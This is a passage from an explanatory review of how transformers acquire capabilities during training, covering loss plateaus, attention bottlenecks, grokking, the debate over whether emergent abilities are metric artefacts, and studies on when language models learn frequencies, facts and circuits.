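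Chen and colleagues call this stage focus. In the next stage, dilution, the embeddings of the common token and the rare tokens move apart, and the rare tokens pay less attention to the common one. The model can then reach a point where it treats all rare tokens alike. If these tokens are equally frequent, nothing in the linear equations separates them. For three tokens, Chen and colleagues show that a small difference in frequency lets the model leave this point, with a growth rate proportional to the difference. Nearly interchangeable tokens could therefore keep a model on a plateau for a long time.

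The theorems describe what happens near each of these points, assuming that the run has reached it. The evidence that a run moves from one point to the next comes from experiments. In an experiment with four tokens, the most common of which made up 75 per cent of the data, attention to that token grew between steps 350 and 550 and then declined for the other tokens. A similar cycle followed for the next most common token. When the same simplified model was trained on Wikipedia articles and on short children's stories, it also focused on common tokens such as "the" and then partly lost that focus. Chen and colleagues tracked only a few tokens in these text experiments, and neither the theory nor the experiments cover interactions between layers or heads.

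### What the network does on the plateau

The loss at a plateau can indicate which partial solution the network has found. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer model with a squared-error loss to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. Each entry was the sum of two products of random numbers between −1 and 1. For about 15,000 steps, the model copied the visible entries and predicted zero for the missing ones. The entries have a mean of zero and a variance of 2/9, so always predicting zero should give an average squared error of about 0.222, close to the 0.2236 measured at step 4,000.

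At that step, making all the attention uniform changed nothing. Inserting the attention weights from the finished model did not help either, because the rest of the network could not yet use them. In the finished model, making the attention uniform raised the error on missing entries from 0.013 to 0.218, almost back to its plateau level.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, then studied a smaller task in more detail. The model reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and must output 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, with 17 subtracted if the sum is 17 or more. For an input that begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6. One layer with one head is enough to solve this task. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention in the main experiments because softmax can itself make gradients vanish.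 Each training step used 256 new sequences, so the plateau can't be the kind seen in grokking, where a network has memorised its training examples but does not yet generalise.

During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly but got most of the others wrong, and it often repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that equalled the next output rose from a low level to about 80 per cent. The hidden states (residual-stream vectors) at different output positions also became nearly parallel. Excluding the first output, their average cosine similarity reached about 0.95, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The untrained model had neither the repetition nor the parallel states, so training produced both. The states were nearly parallel after the attention layer but not before it.

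The two symptoms are related, since a model with almost the same vector at every position will tend to produce the same output everywhere. Repetition is also easy to learn. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Gopalani and Hu saw a related pattern when each output number was the running total of the inputs so far. Their data for that task contained no consecutive repeats, and the model produced few. But it still used only a few different numbers in each output sequence, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8.

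To look for hidden progress, they measured how much of the attention went to the right places:

attention progress = attention to the correct positions / total attention

For each output, the correct positions are those of the one or two inputs it depends on. The measure sums absolute values because linear attention can be negative. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, much more gradually than the accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased notably and repetition and similarity began to fall, while the loss barely moved. Similarly, s in the toy model grows long before the loss falls noticeably.

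### Is attention the bottleneck?

Gopalani and Hu intervened in the training to test whether attention causes the delay, since it could improve before the loss falls without being the cause. In some runs they multiplied the attention to the correct positions by a constant. In others they took parts of a finished model, held them fixed, and trained the rest from random weights.

| Intervention | Plateau | Similarity of hidden states |
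|---|---|---|
| none | long, then a sudden drop | peaks at about 0.95 |
| correct attention multiplied by 10 from the start | shorter | peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| correct attention multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | much longer | stays high for longer |
| finished embeddings, queries and keys supplied | no significant plateau | up to about 0.45 |
| the same, plus the attention layer's value and output matrices | none; slightly faster learning | up to about 0.15 |
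| finished MLP or embeddings supplied, with the final output layer | remains | still nearly parallel |

Finished attention removed the plateau but a finished MLP did not, which is strong evidence that learning where to attend was the main obstacle in this task. The successful intervention also included finished embeddings, but these did not help on their own. Amplifying the correct attention later, at step 25, 50 or 75, made the similarity drop at once and sped up learning.

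This result helps narrow down which parts depend on each other. If attention and the MLP were the u and v of the toy model, supplying either one already trained would have removed the plateau. A trained MLP did not remove it, so the model must still have had at least two interdependent parts to learn. The query and key matrices are obvious candidates, because the attention scores depend on their product, and the value and output matrices multiply the result again. Gopalani and Hu did not test this explanation, and they leave open why attention is slow to learn.

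Their experiments also used Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. With Adam, a small but steady gradient would still produce steps of normal size, so the toy model's plateau would be much shorter. But on a real plateau, the gradient from a small batch may be mostly noise, and dividing by its size doesn't reduce the noise relative to the useful part. Gopalani and Hu also found plateaus with plain stochastic gradient descent, with softmax attention (where the plateau was longer), and in models with up to six layers. Theories based on gradient flow may explain which parts slow one another's learning, but we can't use them to predict how many steps Adam will need.

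### Parallel hidden states in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same symptoms in language models. They gave 100 school science questions to checkpoints of four Pythia models (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and generated eight tokens per question. In the untrained models, the average similarity between the last-layer hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65. It rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest public checkpoint, and fell to about 0.43 by step 600.

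These measurements show that large language models also pass through a phase of nearly parallel hidden states, but not that slow attention learning causes it, since Gopalani and Hu did not intervene in the training of these models. Nearly parallel states also don't imply a flat loss, because a language model's loss is normally falling steeply at this stage. A model that has learned little besides how common each token is would give similar predictions at every position.

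### A transition in the amount of data

Saddle-point theories explain a delay during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead explain a sudden change in attention by asking which attention pattern a given amount of data supports. They studied a one-layer network that has to output the preceding token at every position. This requires what they call a copy head, which does the job of a previous-token head.

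Their Bayesian approach assigns each attention pattern a penalty that combines how poorly the pattern fits the data with how unlikely it was before any data arrived. Copying fits better than uniform attention but is less likely beforehand. Its better fit counts for more as the number of training sequences, P, increases. Hoogland and colleagues use a similar trade-off between loss and complexity to interpret stages of training.

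With softmax attention, the loss has two minima, one near uniform attention and one for copying. For sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five, the copying minimum becomes the lower of the two at about P = 300, and the best solution jumps from near-uniform attention to copying (a first-order transition). With linear attention, according to the theory, the best solution begins to move continuously from no attention towards uniform attention at about P = 23 (a second-order transition). Copying then takes over gradually at several hundred sequences.

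Lavie and colleagues tested this by training ten networks at each of 14 values of P, from 1 to 800. The trained networks closely matched the predicted attention patterns, with both Adam and a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian distribution. The comparison excludes the Adam runs with linear attention that got stuck in a worse solution.

The horizontal axis of Lavie and colleagues' loss curve is the number of training sequences, not training steps. Each point comes from separate networks at or near the end of training. The theory predicts where training should end up if it has enough time to find the best solution, but not how long that takes or what happens on the way. They acknowledge that training does not move down the slope of their cost function, because it changes the attention pattern only indirectly, through the weights.

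A delay before the loss falls does not necessarily mean that the network has seen too little data. When every batch contains new data, the number of examples and the number of steps increase together, so they are easy to confuse. In Gopalani and Hu's task, the model had seen 38,400 sequences by step 150, but the loss had hardly moved. Their task differs from the copying task, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

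The same distinction limits another of Lavie and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that copying appears without warning in softmax transformers because a first-order transition has no precursor. In their theory, networks trained on slightly too little data show no sign that slightly more would produce copying. Their conclusion does not rule out gradual progress toward copying during a single run with enough data.

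More training can end a plateau, but it can't always make up for too little data. In Yüksel and colleagues' experiments, models trained on smaller data sets went through fewer stages. With only 600 training samples, the model attended mostly to the two most important blocks and very little to the third, even after it had begun to fit the noise in its training data.

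## Is the emergence sudden, or only the measurement of it?

The weights can grow steadily while the loss stays on a plateau. Researchers who test a language model often track a score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, rather than the loss or the weights. The mechanism, the loss and the score can each change abruptly while the others change gradually, so neither a jump in the score nor a smooth loss curve shows whether a circuit formed suddenly.

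### How gradual progress can produce a jump

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a test called exact match counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

| Probability per token, p | Loss per token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
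| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The score gains 11 percentage points when p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and 55 when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the second increase in p is less than a third the size of the first. The score can therefore rise steeply without anything special happening inside the model.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to challenge the idea of emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped for the longer answers, but when they rescored the same outputs by roughly how many digits were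 wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

Small test sets can exaggerate a jump. A model with a true accuracy of 1 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test. With more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in another way, because they give full marks whenever the correct option has the highest probability. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the score from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities researchers had identified by hand in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

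Exact match is still the right measure for someone who needs correct sums, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But neither exact match nor the smooth curves can show whether the internal change was sudden or gradual. Both come from four finished models whose sizes span a factor of 500, so they don't show what happens between those sizes or during one model's training.

### Changes that remain under continuous metrics

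*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed three individual models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through training on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2.

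Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option in the two sets of exam questions. This probability began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy, so the pass-or-fail grading had not created the threshold. The Brier score (lower is better) improved earlier, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model was learning the answers. With four options, a model that puts 70 per cent on one option at random and 10 per cent on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that puts 25 per cent on every option scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Smooth Brier curves can therefore partly reflect a model becoming less overconfident.

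In Du and colleagues' experiments, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below 2.2, and it then climbed gradually rather than jumping. That threshold applies only to their setup, because loss values depend on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), however, reports jumps in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

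Averaging over seeds can also hide a jump. If five of ten runs score 100 per cent and five score zero, the average is 50 per cent, although no run scores near that. If more runs succeed as models get larger, the average rises smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts such split results among the discontinuities that remain when researchers use continuous metrics. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, and that researchers often can't yet tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

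### Grokking, where the algorithm is known

To tell whether a mechanism emerges suddenly or only seems to because of how it is measured, researchers need to know what the mechanism is. They know it for one well-studied case of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Power and colleagues first described grokking in small transformers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out the algorithm that such a network learns for modular addition.

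The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them, using the full training set at every step. The network soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 steps to do well on the rest.

The network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using standard identities, such as

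cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the output layer then adds to the logit a multiple of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1 when c is the correct remainder, because a + b and c then differ by a whole number of turns.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4. Removing any of the five from the finished network's logits raised the loss substantially, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent.

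### The three phases of grokking

Nanda and colleagues turned this description into two progress measures. To calculate **restricted loss**, they keep only the parts of the logits that the algorithm produces at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. This loss falls as the algorithm starts to work. To calculate **excluded loss**, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises when the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

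| Phase | Steps | Ordinary loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | training loss falls; test loss stays high | excluded loss falls; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | both stay flat | excluded loss rises; restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | test loss drops suddenly | excluded loss levels off; restricted loss keeps falling |

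The general algorithm therefore develops over thousands of steps in which neither ordinary loss curve changes much. Test accuracy is low at first because the memorising part of the network interferes. Suppose that, for one test pair, the algorithm adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and the memorising part adds 8 to a wrong answer's, so the network gives the wrong answer. If these contributions later change to 6 and 5, the network gives the correct answer. Accuracy on this pair goes from 0 to 1 although both parts changed gradually, and if many pairs switch at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

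This threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the test loss, a continuous measure, also drops suddenly. During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights falls sharply and the weights become concentrated on a few frequencies. So in this network, the useful circuit formed gradually and the memorising part disappeared faster, although cleanup still took 4,600 steps, over three times as long as the memorisation phase.

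Both measures come from the finished network's algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't use the measures to predict when the transition will happen.

### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network replaces a solution that already fits the training data because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In their main run, weights shrank by 0.1 per cent per step, so a weight that no longer helped would halve in about 700 steps. Once the training loss is near zero, its gradient is weak, and weight decay favours any solution that fits the data equally well with smaller weights.

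Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never grokked. Excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this into a theory of competing circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. They argue that grokking needs a memorising circuit that is quick to learn and a generalising circuit that is slower to learn but more efficient. Gradient descent builds the memorising circuit first. The network can then reach the same training loss with smaller weights by strengthening the generalising circuit.

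Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, while the rotation algorithm works for new pairs without any change. For example, if the rotation algorithm needs 100 units of squared weight to produce logits of a given size, whatever the data set, and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 units per example, the two are equally efficient at 1,000 examples. The rotation algorithm is more efficient only when the data set is larger than this critical size.

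Varma and colleagues tested the assumption behind this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. As the data set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the rotation algorithm did not.

The theory also led them to predict two effects that nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking:** a network that generalises should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its original data. Test accuracy did fall, from near-perfect to near zero, and the drop occurred at about the same data size however strong the weight decay was.
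- **Semi-grokking:** near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and a middling test accuracy. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended this way. One example settled at 83 per cent.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking. The network had already found a solution that fitted the remaining examples perfectly, so an explanation based only on how hard that solution is to find would not predict that the network would lose it. Semi-grokking was rare, and the theory allowed for it but did not require it.

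The theory doesn't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, although other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards efficient circuits.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same roughly 3,800 examples tens of thousands of times, with strong weight decay. A language model in pretraining sees far more text and typically repeats little of it. It has much less opportunity to memorise its whole training set, so its loss on new text usually falls together with training loss.

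To test the effect of reusing training data, Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict repeated parts of random sequences, the task that induction heads solve. When every step used new sequences, training and test loss dropped sharply together. When the network saw only 512 sequences, it memorised them first and generalised later. A sharp drop in loss can therefore occur without grokking, and limited data adds the delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. With modular addition, training on at least 60 per cent of the pairs also removed the delay.

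Varma and colleagues give another reason not to expect the same pattern in a language model. Modular addition has two very different kinds of solution, with nothing in between. Language needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop. The model could then shift from one to the next without a single large jump.

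Barez and colleagues report that general-purpose language models have shown behaviour resembling grokking, but that current studies have not shown that grokking's quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining. The order of events in grokking has reappeared elsewhere, though. They cite a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge rapidly improved. We can't use the critical data sizes and step counts from modular addition to predict when such a change will happen in a language model.

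### Abrupt steps within a smooth loss

Conversely, a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, it learned each of the six output digits in a separate, rapid step. Most of these steps appeared as bumps in the average loss, but one was not visible because it overlapped with the end of another.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that much of what a language model learns may consist of such steps. They call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

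pₖ ∝ k^−(1+α)

After the network has learned n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the others. Adding up their shares gives

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

This is the smooth power law that researchers observe when they make language models larger, although here every improvement is a discrete step. The steps soon become too small to notice. The next step removes about α/n of the avoidable loss, which is only 0.4 per cent for α = 0.4 and n = 100.

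Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer (not a transformer). They trained it on 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the total loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes, perhaps because, as they suggest, those tokens depend on several quanta. This explanation makes the hypothesis hard to test, because assuming more quanta can account for any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They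 also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on one million tokens of text across five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly. These changes came at consistent points in different runs, so chance in a single run can't explain all of them.

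### Searching for hidden breakthroughs

Several changes in the model can also affect the loss on a single token. Suppose one change lowers it by 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 1,200, and another lowers it by 0.5 between steps 1,200 and 1,400. The loss falls at a steady rate throughout, so neither change stands out.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such changes by splitting the movement of the weights into directions. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

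1. At successive checkpoints, find new directions in weight space in which the loss curves most strongly. Discard those along which movement raised the average loss over training.
2. For each token x and direction b, estimate how much the movement along b changed the token's loss.
3. Add up these changes over training and, for each direction, group the tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

The estimate in the second step is mainly the product of the slope of the loss along b and the distance the weights moved along b:

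change in loss ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ)

A further term corrects for curvature. If the slope along b is −2 and the weights move 0.1 in that direction, that movement lowers the token's loss by about 0.2.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by digit position. It didn't separate the tokens that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51 per cent of any group. With POLCA, such tokens made up 97 per cent of the purest group. This comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because POLCA groups the tokens again for every direction and so has more chances to find a pure group.

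In the POLCA study, a breakthrough is hidden if it begins after the average loss has flattened, which happened at about step 1,000 in this network. Thirty-six per cent of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But the formula dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has such a point. The percentage therefore shows only that many groups changed late, and the evidence that they changed abruptly comes from the shapes of the curves.

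A second experiment trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. One such group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups showed sudden changes along one direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly.

A sudden change along one direction need not change the model's behaviour, because movement along other directions can offset it. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.4 while movement along the others raises it by 0.3, the loss falls by only 0.1. Kangaslahti and colleagues also found that movement along a single direction can lower the loss for some groups of tokens and raise it for others. Their method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on small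 models. Their results are good evidence that a smooth average can hide distinct learning events, but not that most learning in large models is abrupt.

### What "phase change" can and cannot claim

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a system's equilibrium state as a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value. At that value, some property of the system, or its rate of change, jumps or becomes infinite, but only in the idealised limit of infinitely many particles. In a finite system the change is merely steep, and it gets steeper as the system grows.

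A training run differs from a physical phase transition because the number of steps measures time, not a control parameter, and the network is still changing instead of being in equilibrium. Under gradient flow, the weights and the loss change continuously. To show that a sudden drop in the loss is a phase transition in the physical sense, researchers would at least have to show that the drop keeps getting sharper as the network or the data set grows, which a steep curve from one model can't establish.

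Varma and colleagues' critical data size is a closer analogue. The amount of data acts as the control parameter, and they measured test accuracy after training had settled. But this result, like Lavie and colleagues' transition to copying, is about the final state of training, not how fast a circuit forms.

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale of the graph. Cleanup in the grokking network took about a third of the first 14,000 steps, but only 12 per cent of the full 40,000-step run. The induction-head window in large models covers 1 or 2 per cent of training, but contains billions of tokens. A claim about a phase change is therefore informative only if it specifies what changed, over how many steps, and how far apart the measurements were.

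*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends checking whether an apparent jump survives a change of metric, data subset or prompt, and whether a mechanism accounts for it. The induction phase change does well on the metric and mechanism checks, since it appears in the loss, which is continuous, and in the heads' attention patterns. Individual heads may still develop gradually, because their contributions add up. The result is more limited across data subsets, because Şahin and colleagues found no sudden improvement at positions where copying fails. The evidence therefore supports a phase change in copying, but not across in-context learning as a whole.

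## What determines when a capability is acquired?

Language models learn to copy within the first few billion tokens of training, but they acquire many other capabilities much later or not at all. The timing depends on how common and simple the relevant pattern is, how much irrelevant context the model must ignore, how repetitive the training data are, and chance. The evidence consists of correlations, controlled experiments, and a few derivations for toy models.

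### Common and simple patterns come first

The link between frequency and timing is a correlation, though a strong one. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) gives the full results of the one-million-token study from the previous section, which saved 222 checkpoints from each of five runs with 124-million-parameter models. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens the models generated were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, the models kept repeating common phrases such as "of the first".

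An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using only counts from the training text. At about step 1,000, the transformers' losses most resembled those of a 1-gram model, which uses only how often each token occurs. Their losses then most resembled those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

Chang and colleagues counted a token as acquired when its loss had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. Token frequency alone explained 76 per cent of the variation in when tokens were acquired (on a logarithmic scale). Adding five other features, including context length and part of speech, raised this to only 78 per cent. The definition of acquisition partly explains this result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 15.6 bits. A token that makes up 5 per cent of the text has a loss of only 4.3 bits once the model has learned its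 frequency. This is already below the halfway point, so the token counts as acquired even if the model can't yet predict where it will appear.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope et al., 2024) tests more directly what models rely on. It measures the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text generated from 1-gram and 2-gram models. In the 1-gram text, tokens have their usual frequencies but come in random order. A model that has learned only these frequencies gets the lowest possible loss on this text, while one that predicts real phrases gets a higher loss.

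The loss on 1-gram text reached its first low point before the loss on 2-gram text, and both low points came between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models came to rely on longer patterns, and later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to in-context learning of the text's unusual statistics. The seed barely affected these curves.

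This experiment changed the test data, not the training data, so it shows what the models relied on but not why they learned in this order. Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to the statistical moments (averages, pairwise correlations and so on) of the vectors that represent the tokens. The theorem connects their result to earlier work on images, where networks also learn low-order moments first, but it does not prove that training must follow this order.

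Two 2025 studies cited by Biderman and colleagues support this order. Chang and Bergen found that language models learn a subnetwork for token pairs early in training, and Michaelov and colleagues found the same progression from single tokens to pairs and triples across model sizes and architectures. But these results don't separate simplicity from frequency, because a pair of tokens occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur unusually often. Artificial data could help settle this, because an experimenter can make a complicated pattern more common than an unrelated simple one.

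### Finding one relevant token among many

Some predictions depend on a single token in a long context, so the model has to learn both which position to attend to and what to do with the token there. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derived how long this takes in a toy model with one attention score per position and one weight matrix. The input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix.

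Under gradient flow and some simplifying assumptions, two numbers describe the whole training run. The first, w, measures how far the weight matrix has moved towards the correct one. The second, Δa, is the amount by which the last position's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

dΔa/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

As in the induction model of Muşat and colleagues, the output weights move first. After that, each number speeds up the other. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is approximately

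t ≈ ½ T√d ln(ε T√d)

For T = 512 and d = 64, a 10 per cent fall takes about 12,000 time units. Doubling the length of the sequence raises this to about 27,000, and so does quadrupling the number of dimensions. (In the induction model, which has to learn two attention patterns, the wait grows with the square of the context length.)

### How repetition shortens the wait

Zucchet and colleagues used the same toy model to study two kinds of repetition. In one, the relevant vector appears B times in the context, so uniform attention already gives it B times as much weight, and the wait before the model acquires the capability shrinks in proportion to 1/B.

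Repetition across examples works less directly. Suppose that the relevant vector is usually random, but in a share p of the examples it is always the same one. The weight matrix learns to handle this vector quickly, which gives attention a reason to move to the right position. Better attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The wait becomes proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

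When d = 64, repeating one vector in 20 per cent of the examples shortens the plateau by about 44 per cent, and repeating it in half of them shortens it by about 75 per cent. The plateau is shorter even when the test data contain no repetition. But the advantage is temporary, because the model eventually learns the other directions more slowly than it would from varied data.

Experiments with small transformers confirmed the direction of these effects but not the exact formulas. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the plateau grew as T^0.80 and d^1.29, whereas the theory predicts exponents of about 1 and 0.5. On a recall task that an induction head can solve, repetition within the context made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across examples up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led the models to learn shortcuts. For instance, if the queried item appears several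 times with the same answer, a model can succeed by picking the most frequent answer without matching the item to its earlier appearances.

### The plateau before a model recalls facts

Repetition has a similar effect on factual knowledge. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, an employer and a degree subject. Each biography used sentence templates to state the attributes in random order. For each person, the researchers reserved some templates for testing, so the model could not succeed by memorising sentences.

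The model first learned how common each attribute value was. With 100 equally common degree subjects, for example, a model that knows nothing about individuals can reach a loss of 4.6 at best. The loss then stayed at this level for a while before the model began to learn facts about particular people.

The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. When everyone appears equally often, doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This could mean the model needs to see several biographies of someone before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. But an intervention showed that attention was also a bottleneck.

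The researchers saved a model at various points in training. They then restarted training from the original random weights, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with the saved model's. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, there was no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, the model attended mostly to words that identify the type of attribute, such as "degree", rather than to the person's name.

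During the plateau, attention to the name increased at the positions where the model had to recall an attribute. This fits the usual account of factual recall, in which early layers combine the parts of a name, MLPs retrieve facts about the person, and a late attention layer selects the relevant one. Until that attention layer links the name to these positions, errors in predicting an attribute send little useful gradient back to the name. The attention measurements are correlational, but together with the intervention they are good evidence that the recall circuit forms during the plateau.

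The researchers varied how often each person appeared by sampling the i-th person with probability proportional to i^−α, so everyone is equally common at α = 0. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common tenth would account for about half of all biographies. The model can learn its recall circuit from these people's biographies and then use it for everyone else. More uneven distributions lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

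After the plateau, an uneven distribution becomes a disadvantage because the model rarely sees most people. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally avoided much of this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge than any fixed distribution tested. Most of these experiments used a single seed, although five seeds gave very similar results in the basic setup.

### How much does the seed matter?

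Average performance develops at similar times in different runs. In the *PolyPythias* runs, which repeat training with different random seeds, accuracy on the easier tests began to improve at about step 1,000 at every model size. Van der Wal and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints of each model size into five states, based on properties of the weights such as their overall magnitude and variance. The table shows the average step at which runs moved to the next state and how much that step varied across seeds.

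| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

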